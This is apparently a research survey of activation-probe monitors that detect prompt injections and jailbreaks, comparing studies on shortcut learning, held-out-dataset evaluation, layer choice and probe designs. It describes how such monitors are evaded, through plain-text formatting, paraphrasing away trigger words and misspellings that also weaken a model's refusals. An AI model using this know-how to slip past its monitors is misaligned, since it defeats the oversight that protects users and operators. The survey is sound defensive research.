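| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The standard probe detects something about the injection, since it usually ranks an attack above its twin. But it flags four out of five twins, which contain no injection, and it flags harmless instructions almost as often as plain-text attacks. All three probes scored near 1.00 on the standard evaluation, which therefore could not distinguish the probe in the first column from the one in the third.

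Kale and Vishwanath added a clean twin, a look-alike and a plain-text version of each of the 445 to 584 formatted attacks in a model's training set, along with every moment of the clean runs. These additions increased the number of negatives by only about a tenth. As in the toy example with a shared template feature, the position and the formatting now appear in both classes, so neither predicts the label by itself. The harmless sentences in the test look-alikes were not in the training data, so the probe is unlikely to have just memorised its new negatives.

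An ablation at a fixed layer shows that the two kinds of negative fix different shortcuts. With the standard data, the regression at that layer flagged 57% of twins and 96% of look-alikes. Adding only twins reduced false alarms on twins to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes to 12% and on twins to 37%. With both, the rates were 16% on twins and 9% on look-alikes. Replacing the added twins with an equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversation only reduced false alarms on twins to 45%, so a developer gains little from adding harmless data that does not match the attacks' position.

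Probes may detect some attacks in known applications by recognising repeated strings. AgentDojo uses one attacker account for all its banking attacks and one email address for the attacks in two other applications. Kale and Vishwanath did not test with new accounts.

Qin and colleagues ran none of these controls on BASIS. BASIS is unlikely to rely on position as a shortcut, because each prompt is a single request with the data in a fixed place. The more worrying possibility is that the probe responds to any instruction in the data, or to any text that draws attention away from the developer's prompt. An AUROC of 1.000 against plain texts does not rule this out, because Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes also scored near 1.00 in their usual test but flagged 98% of look-alikes. A simple check would be to give BASIS a customer review that ends by asking human readers to reply with only an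 order number.

### Harmless text in other templates

The harmless look-alikes in Kale and Vishwanath's training data all use the formatted block. The other templates appear only in attacks, so the probe could still learn to treat a prefix such as "TODO:" as a sign of an attack. Kale and Vishwanath tested this by putting harmless notices after that prefix and after the imitation system marker.

| Harmless notices flagged | Regression, standard data | Regression, matched negatives |
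|---|---|---|
| Two prefixes, known applications | 92% | 49% |
| Two prefixes, new applications | 69% | 21% |
| Formatted block, known applications | 95% | 11% |
| Formatted block, new applications | 81% | 10% |

This tests the repair on held-out templates, and it transfers only in part. In known applications, matched negatives in one template roughly halve the false alarms in two others, but the remaining rate is still more than four times that for the formatted block. The probe discounts one wrapper much better than wrappers in general. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every template, which is sensible but doesn't help with a template nobody has thought of.

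They also varied the number of attack templates in the training data. In one version of the matched-negative probe, all the positive examples from attacked runs used the formatted block. In new applications, this version flagged 30% to 55% of plain-text attacks, depending on the model, compared with 51% to 81% for the probe trained on all six templates. The paper does not make clear whether the plain-text attacks stayed in the one-template probe's training data. If they did not, the probe was tested on an unseen format and missed about half of the attacks or more. If they did, the result shows that training on more varied templates helps even with a format already in the training data.

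For attacks in the formatted block, a probe trained on only that block matched or slightly exceeded the six-template probe's AUROC against clean twins in new applications, on all six models. In known applications it also flagged fewer twins, 0% to 9% compared with 4% to 27%. One possible reason is that the other five templates add many attacks without twins of their own, which makes position in the conversation informative again. A developer who tested only on the familiar template would conclude that one template was enough, or even better than six.

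Every probe was trained on the formatted attack block used in the main tests, and a text-only filter shows how much this overlap can help. The filter is a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In new applications, it ranked formatted attacks against their twins with an AUROC of 0.99, better than the probe's 0.92. The attack block has the same wording in every application. Without the formatting, the filter's AUROC fell to 0.78 and the probe's to 0.85. At the default threshold, the filter flagged none of the plain-text attacks.

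### Fewer false alarms and lower scores in new applications

Matched negatives still prevented false alarms on the two applications left out of training, but they also made the probes miss more plain-text attacks, as described earlier.

| New applications | Standard probe | Regression, standard data | Regression, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
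| Harmless instructions flagged | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The standard probe flags 95% of the plain-text attacks, but it also flags 82% of harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop, so its alarms hardly distinguish the two. The matched-negative probe flags 58% of the attacks and 15% of the harmless instructions. It misses many more attacks, but its alarms are more informative.

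Most of the drop comes from the look-alikes. In the ablation, the regression flagged 87% of plain-text attacks in new applications when trained on the standard data, 76% with twins added and 60% with look-alikes added. The probe learns from look-alikes that a message with an instruction-like frame can be harmless, and this apparently lowers its scores for all instruction-like text in unfamiliar surroundings. Training on a third application did not solve the problem, as it changed the AUROC for formatted attacks against their clean twins by at most 0.04.

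The threshold matters a great deal when a monitor sends its alarms to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the resulting workload for traffic in which 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. At the default threshold in known applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, while the probe with matched negatives would send 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

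Stricter thresholds narrow the gap, because for every probe, a threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary tool outputs is above the scores of most clean twins. The table shows the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that each probe flags at two strict thresholds.

| Successful attacks flagged | Standard probe | Regression, standard data | Regression, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
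| Known applications, threshold from training traffic | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| New applications, threshold from training traffic | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| New applications, threshold from their own traffic | 87% | 82% | 74% |

In known applications, most of the gain in detection comes from the better classifier. In new ones, the standard probe is better if the operator can set the threshold on the new application's traffic. Results with that threshold also differ widely between models, which the medians in the second row don't show. The matched-negative probe flagged about 21 percentage points more successful attacks than the standard probe on both Qwen models, but 9 points fewer on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 16 points fewer on gpt-oss-20b. Each comparison uses 111 to 318 successful attacks, and the intervals are wide. Even a 35-point difference on Gemma-4-31B is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

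The attacks that the matched-negative probe missed were often harmless in practice. On four of the six models, the agent had obeyed far fewer of them than of the attacks the probe caught. The probe's AUROC against clean twins was at least 0.96 for every model on successful attacks, but as low as 0.81 on attacks the agent ignored. Luo and colleagues found the opposite for jailbreaks, with successful ones scoring lower. This may be because an injection only works if the model treats it as an instruction, which should leave a strong trace, while a jailbreak often works by making a harmful request look less harmful. The two studies used different models and features, so this explanation is only a guess.

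### Why validation could not choose a layer

The validation set was 20% of the training tasks and contained the same applications and templates as the rest, so validation scores were near 1.0 at most layers. Almost every layer holds enough information to separate these familiar examples, and a difference of a few thousandths between two layers could easily come from which tasks happened to be in the set.

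Kale and Vishwanath applied the middle-layer rule to layers within 0.005 of the best, which at least fixed the choice of layer before anyone looked at the test data. They then plotted each layer's AUROC, measured against clean twins, with depth expressed as a share of the model's layers. The next table shows that result alongside the detection rates in new applications, using a threshold that flags 5% of clean twins.

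| Model | Attacks caught, standard probe | Attacks caught, matched negatives | Chosen layer compared with the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% | Best |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% | Best |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% | Best |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% | 0.04 AUROC lower |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% | 0.04 AUROC lower |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% | 0.08 AUROC lower |

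Both the standard and the matched-negative probe transferred worst at the earliest layers, which fits the earlier evidence that activations there carry little context. Past those layers, transfer did not reliably improve with depth. The middle layer was best on three models, while on Qwen3.5-9B the best layers were early, though evidently not the very first.

The matched-negative probe also did worst on the three models where the middle layer was the wrong choice, so the layer may explain part of its poor transfer there. It can't explain all of it, because on Qwen3.5-9B the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 at the chosen layer, and a gain of 0.08 from a better layer would raise that to about 0.92, still below the 0.96 to 0.99 on the three models at the top of the table. Adding matched negatives to the same classifier raised Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC by a similar amount, from 0.77 to 0.84, so the choice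 of layer and the choice of training data mattered about equally for ranking on this model. The large reductions in false alarms in the ablation came from the data alone, because the layer was fixed.

A validation set from an application not used in training could be more useful for choosing the layer. AgentDojo has four applications, so one could train on two, choose the layer on the third and report results on the fourth. Choosing a layer for unseen templates would also require separate sets of templates, as with the prefilling attacks, with look-alikes in each set.

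## Eighteen prompt datasets, each held out in turn

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, changed much more between training and testing than Kale and Vishwanath did when they switched applications. He combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. After merging Gandalf, which had only 114 prompts, into the similar Mosscap, he tested probes on each of the 17 resulting datasets after training them on the rest.

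The last column shows a linear probe's accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was left out of training. The probe used the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B (the last of 32 layers, counting from 0) and a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 91% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 43% |
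| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | 56% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool responses | 1,054 | 100% | 99% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71% |
| Mosscap with Gandalf | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 79% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play and similar jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 79% |
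| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 10,000 | 50% | 69% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 5,000 | 40% | 78% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, political bias | 546 | 37% | 78% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 8,236 | 30% | 97% |
| Enron | Business emails | 10,000 | 0% | 83% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,000 | 0% | 95% |
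| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% | over 99% |

### When the dataset gives away the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets as the source also predicts the label. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt, which gives the model a password and forbids revealing it. A probe that recognised this system prompt could classify all of Mosscap correctly without using the user's message.

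Based on the dataset sizes, a classifier that used only each prompt's source dataset and always predicted the more common label there would be right about 90% of the time. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of attacks in that dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97, although it couldn't distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt within any dataset. An AUROC of 0.99 on a random split of this collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects attacks.

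The email datasets suggest this happens in practice. A probe trained on part of Enron correctly classified 99.2% of the remaining Enron emails. When Fomin left Enron out of training, the probe flagged about 17% of Enron emails as attacks. The other datasets with emails, LLMail and BIPIA, consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe had probably learned to treat email formatting as a sign of an attack.

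### The gap between cross-validation and LODO

For each dataset D_i, the LODO result is

LODO_i = M(f_−i, D_i)

where f_−i is a probe trained on every dataset except D_i, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The procedure needs 17 probes. Fomin compared it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the whole collection at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.

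| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models score about the same under cross-validation, but the two smallest score well below the others under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Even the LODO figures may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer and token position for the models by their LODO accuracy.

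The loss in accuracy when a dataset is held out varies much more between datasets than between models. Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on a dataset's other prompts with one trained without that dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav and from 99.5% to 79.4% on Mosscap, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard. The official test sets contain different prompts from the LODO samples, so small differences mean little.

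Detection rates on the same dataset can also differ greatly between models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that the old LODO results still apply.

Single-class datasets do not account for the whole gap. Accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower under LODO on the mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is nearly all attacks. The probe is almost always right under either test on sources such as Dolly and OpenOrca, so their smaller gaps reduce the overall gap.

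### Combining scores from 17 probes

A dataset with only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores from all the held-out datasets. These scores come from different probes. If one probe generally gives lower scores than another, its attacks may rank below the other's harmless prompts. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that such offsets can bias a pooled AUROC.

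Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe one reason classifiers score held-out attacks too low. Holding out attacks lowers their share of the training data, and classifiers tend to give scores close to that share. On random data, holding out one example at a time gave logistic regression an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance.

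In Fomin's collection, attacks make up about 39% of the training data when BIPIA is held out and 52% when Enron is. He weighted the examples so that attacks and harmless prompts counted equally in each round, which should remove most of the bias caused by this difference. Other offsets between the probes could remain.

The mixed datasets provide a check, because a single probe produces all the scores for each one. Their AUROCs under LODO ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so on BIPIA the probe's ranking fails as well as its threshold. A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), ranks each held-out dataset's attacks against one fixed pool of harmless prompts, which gives even an all-attack dataset its own AUROC and makes the datasets easier to compare.

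### Depth under LODO

Fomin tested five layers of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Average accuracy rose with depth to 82.3% at layer 27, then fell to 81.8% at layer 31. Most of the rise comes from BIPIA, which makes up a seventh of the collection. The last row, calculated from his results, shows the average without BIPIA.

| Accuracy under LODO | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
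|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 7% | 8% | 14% | 60% | 63% |
| LLMail | 58% | 56% | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| Mosscap | 63% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| InjecAgent | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| HarmBench | 46% | 43% | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| All prompts | 72% | 72% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| All except BIPIA | 82% | 83% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

Without BIPIA, the gain from layer 19 to layer 27 shrinks from about 11 percentage points to 4. The BIPIA results also depend on the threshold. At layer 19, the probe labelled almost every BIPIA prompt harmless. This could mean that it couldn't recognise the attacks, or only that their scores had dropped below 0.5. In Fomin's calibration analysis, the best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for Jayavibhav.

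The best layer also depends on the token position and the kind of attack. At the last formatting token, layer 31 averaged 78.9% and layer 27 averaged 76.5%. Moving from the end of the user's message to that token lowered accuracy on InjecAgent from 99.9% to 72.1% at layer 27, but only from 98.9% to 94.9% at layer 31. The same move raised accuracy on HarmBench by about 20 points at both layers.

Results from Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, were similar. Average accuracy was 83.0% at layer 50 and 82.5% at the final layer. The shallower probe was better on BIPIA (59.5% against 42.1%) and much worse on InjecAgent (28.7% against 64.8%). Both datasets contain indirect injections, so a developer who knew the attack type still couldn't tell which layer to use.

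None of these experiments included a layer from the first half of a model, so they can't test whether shallow probes fail. They are evidence against a general rule that the deepest available layer transfers best.

### Holding out a whole attack category

LODO can still leave datasets closely related to the held-out one in training, so Fomin also held out entire categories, such as both collections of plain harmful requests. This reduced average accuracy by another 2.6 points and pooled AUROC by 2.8 points.

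| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Almost all the additional loss on attacks came from plain harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in activation space, and a probe trained on one can apparently recognise requests from the other. The 91% on AdvBench therefore overstates how well the probe would detect harmful requests without a similar dataset in its training data.

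The small losses on jailbreaks and injections are harder to interpret. Training apparently still included mixed datasets that contain jailbreaks, such as Jayavibhav and Qualifire, so the categories weren't wholly absent. Training on one dataset may also be poor preparation for related ones. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed BIPIA and InjecAgent from training along with it.

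Holding out categories gives a stricter test on average, but it can hide large differences within a category. Under LODO, accuracy differed by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench and by 36 between InjecAgent and BIPIA.

### Weights that depend on one dataset

Fomin used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for shortcuts. An SAE is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept. The SAE for layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token.

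A linear probe on these features has one weight per feature. Fomin measured how much of each weight survives when he retrains the probe without one of the datasets. Coefficient retention for feature j is

r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

where w_j is the weight after training on everything and w_j^(−i) is the weight without dataset i. Here is an invented example with three datasets.

| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | r |
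|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Contains an email header | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The second feature looks just as important in the full probe, but nearly all its weight comes from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, he found 14 shortcuts (28%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

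Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they looked like useful attack features. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset. A developer who checked only how often features occur in each class would not have recognized these six as shortcuts.

However, a feature with low retention may still be relevant to attacks. If only Mosscap contained attempts to extract a password, a feature that detected those attempts perfectly would lose its weight when Mosscap was removed. Retention measures dependence on a single source, so it can be low both for a feature that detects a rare attack and for one that detects an email header.

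Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose 2.8 points on Deepset and fell 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Other features seem to carry the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. He also multiplies each feature's contribution to a score by r to give users explanations that rely less on one dataset. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but no one has checked whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

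### How easily activations reveal the dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with SAE features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. With ordinary activations, it was 86.4% at layer 27 and 89.1% at layer 31. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about a prompt's source that a probe could use as a shortcut, and moving to the deeper layer doesn't remove it.

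This information overlaps with what the attack probe uses. Fomin found that the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets accounted for 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, by the same kind of measure as Doda's E. Sixteen random directions out of 4,096 would account for about 0.4%.

Some overlap between source and harm is inevitable in this collection. A classifier can tell Mosscap from Dolly by anything that differs between password attacks and ordinary instructions, including the presence of an attack, so the 9.2% doesn't show that the model itself mixes up source and harm. Datasets that each contained equal numbers of both classes would allow a clearer test.

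### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Making classifiers work on new sources of data is called domain generalisation, and researchers have developed many methods for it. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The changes below are in percentage points, apparently of average LODO accuracy.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
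| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weights | Gives small datasets a more modest boost | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Shortcut removal (Gemma) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

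The first two remedies require a classifier to work without information about the source, which it cannot do when datasets contain only one class. Mosscap contains only attacks and Dolly only harmless questions, so removing everything that distinguishes the two datasets would also remove what distinguishes those attacks from those questions. Subspace projection therefore had mixed results, raising accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowering it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect. Domain-adversarial training was also uneven, and Fomin found no settings that both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

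The weighting methods change how much each example counts but add no new combinations of format and content. Inverse-frequency weighting makes HarmBench's 400 prompts count as much as BIPIA's 15,000, but HarmBench still contains no harmless requests. Class balancing could add little because the original probe already used it. Zeroing the shortcut features leaves other features that carry the same information.

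These failures are not unusual. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under the same conditions and found that ordinary training did at least as well. Choosing settings by leave-one-domain-out validation gave ordinary training an average test accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 67.0% when the validation data came from the training sources. This is a reason for caution about choosing a layer or other settings on a held-out source, although most of the difference came from one dataset.

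Fomin tuned the remedies only to a reasonable extent, so better versions may exist. He did not try matched negatives, which greatly reduced false alarms for Kale and Vishwanath.

### Trigger words and sentence patterns

Fomin's analysis shows that a probe could use the source of a prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts to find out which surface features matter. They trained classifiers on the last token at the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on a random 20% test split.

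The same kind of probe missed most harmful requests from other datasets, even without a jailbreak template. The Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless Alpaca instructions, caught 15.2% of AdvBench and 7.5% of HarmBench. Across seven models and two training sets, the best results were 43.4% on AdvBench and 30.5% on HarmBench. Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so the results don't show how much a lower threshold would have helped.

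Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them to change the sentence pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

In the notation of the earlier two-feature example, T is the sentence pattern and H is the harmful content. The original requests are (1, 1), the harmless versions are (1, 0) and the paraphrases are (0, 0). The training data included almost no examples like (1, 0), and the probes mostly tracked T. Han and colleagues avoided this shortcut by adding similar harmless rewrites to their training data.

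Paraphrasing may have affected the result by fixing the wording as well as by changing the pattern. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded like the original words, and their instructions give "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", so some rewrites were probably odd or meaningless. The experiment also lacks the fourth combination, harmful requests paraphrased into an unfamiliar pattern, which would measure missed attacks directly.

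Separate evidence suggests that the probes responded to vocabulary. They flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarmingly worded questions. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the random splits, so the wording alone was enough to separate the classes. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca missed more than half of AdvBench's requests at every layer tested, although all of them had scored at least 94% on the random split. First-layer probes detected 23% to 33% of the requests. The middle layer was best on Gemma-3-4B (38%) and Qwen2.5-14B (46%), and the last layer was best on Llama-3.1-8B (42%).

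The models themselves could classify the prompts much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues did not report this test on the rewritten prompts, so the models may have relied partly on trigger words too. Still, the result suggests that a probe might do better if the model were already classifying the prompt when the probe read its activation. David and Fomin arrange this by adding a short instruction after the user's message.

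## Probe designs compared on held-out datasets

Fomin's probes used a single token, and a probe that draws on more of the prompt might hold up better on an unseen dataset. David, Fomin and LeVi tested this with five designs in *Latent Undertow* (2026). They expanded Fomin's collection to 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, adding harmless material such as Python exercises, customer-support chats and tool calls. They tested each design under LODO at layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

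- The linear probe uses the last token of the user's message.
- The mean-pooled linear probe averages the activations of the last 16 tokens.
- The MLP applies a small network to every token of the message and averages the results.
- The attention probe also covers every token but learns how much weight each one gets.
- MultiMax has ten heads, and each head keeps only its highest value across the tokens.

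The attention and MultiMax designs follow *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% | 38.9% |
| Mean-pooled linear | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% | 44.3% |
| MLP | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% | 40.6% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% | 46.3% |
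| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% | 44.3% |

The accuracy column covers all 29 datasets, while the other columns cover only the seven that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Every design did much worse on new datasets than the linear probe did under random splits, where it had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

The attention probe has the best mean AUROC and also varies least between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.057 compared with 0.164 for the linear probe. But the comparison covers only seven datasets, and one of them, AgentDojo, has only about 50 harmless prompts. David and colleagues also trained the two linear probes on rescaled activations for up to 1,000 passes through the data, and the other three probes on unscaled activations for five passes, so some of the differences in the results could come from the training.

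### Fewer false alarms and fewer detections

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 makes the newer designs look better than they are. The next table, calculated from the results for each dataset, separates datasets containing only attacks from those containing only harmless prompts.

| Probe | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 79% | 16% |
| Mean-pooled linear | 68% | 13% |
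| MLP | 70% | 11% |
| Attention | 64% | 8% |
| MultiMax | 63% | 7% |

The attention and MultiMax probes flag fewer prompts, both attacks and harmless ones. The held-out datasets contain about four times as many harmless prompts as attacks, so flagging fewer prompts raises accuracy even though the probes miss more attacks.

A few datasets account for much of the difference between designs. On xLAM, a set of harmless tool calls, the linear probe flagged 93% of prompts and the attention probe flagged under 1%. On LLMail's injected emails, the linear probe caught 79% and the attention probe 23%. The linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, while MultiMax, the most accurate design overall, caught only 7%. Without xLAM and OpenOrca, the two harmless sets that favour it most, the attention probe would have an accuracy of 79.4%, below the linear probe's 80.9%. All five designs flagged at least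 97% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations with several rounds of tool use.

Other comparisons of probe designs give mixed results for linear probes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a single-layer linear probe had the best mean AUROC on a held-out test, ahead of two kinds of MLP. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. It reports that most designs are about equally robust, but linear probes can be much less robust depending on their training.

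### Good rankings on different scales

The MLP is better than the linear probe at ranking attacks above harmless prompts within a typical dataset (0.844 against 0.814). When David and colleagues merged the scores from all seven datasets, the MLP did worse than the linear probe (0.747 against 0.796).

| | Dataset A: attacks | Dataset A: harmless | Dataset B: attacks | Dataset B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
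| MLP | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Linear | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 |

The MLP ranks datasets A and B perfectly, so its mean AUROC is 1. Merging the datasets gives six attacks and six harmless prompts, or 36 pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt. The three attacks in B score below the three harmless prompts in A, so the MLP gets nine pairs wrong and its pooled AUROC is 27/36, or 0.75. The linear probe gets one of nine pairs wrong in each dataset, so its mean AUROC is 0.89. Its scores are on the same scale in both datasets, so its pooled AUROC is also 0.89.

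Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that researchers who pool scores usually don't mean to penalise inconsistent score levels. Averaging avoids this penalty, but *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* notes that averages are noisy on small datasets.

Merging the datasets also gives large ones more influence. BIPIA supplies nearly half the attacks in the merged set, and about 95% of the harmless prompts they are ranked against come from other datasets. The MLP classified only 33% of BIPIA correctly at a threshold of 0.5, the lowest share of the five designs. The two designs that did best on BIPIA, mean-pooled linear and MultiMax, also have the two highest AUROCs on the merged set. The attention probe's AUROC drops even more than the MLP's when the scores are merged, from 0.918 to 0.810.

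Pooled results matter in practice because an operator who wants one threshold for several products needs scores on a common scale. However, as in Fomin's pooled results, some of the shifts may come from using a different probe for each dataset, which a deployed monitor would not do. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes measures that could help locate the failure. One compares a group's positive examples with other groups' negatives, and another does the reverse. Here, they would show whether BIPIA's attacks score too low or the other datasets' harmless prompts score too high.

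### Typing errors and the readout position

David and colleagues also tested the designs on misspelled prompts. They trained the probes on clean text, used random splits instead of held-out datasets, and added errors to the test prompts in two ways.

The first method puts several errors near the end of the message. It changes a final question mark to a full stop, makes a neighbouring-key error in the last word and in an earlier one, capitalises a letter too soon, and adds or removes the final full stop. Not every edit fits every prompt, so the average change was 3.3 characters. The second method puts a neighbouring-key error in every second word.

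The table shows the change in the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean-pooled linear | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The errors near the end are almost exactly at the position the linear probe uses. An MLP that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe, so the loss here depends on the readout position rather than the type of classifier. Averaging over the whole message protects the MLP from a few local errors, but not from errors throughout the text.

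A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of the effect remains ten tokens later. David and colleagues measured the rotation at four layers in each of three models and found no consistent trend with depth. Moving a last-token probe to another layer therefore seems unlikely to protect it from typos, though they tested the probes only at layer 31.

The models usually still interpreted the misspelled prompts correctly. A separate language model rated the intent as preserved in 94.6% of 594 pairs of responses. But with errors in every second word, Llama switched from refusing to complying on about 20% of malicious prompts. So an attacker can use misspellings to weaken both the probe and the model's refusals without access to either.

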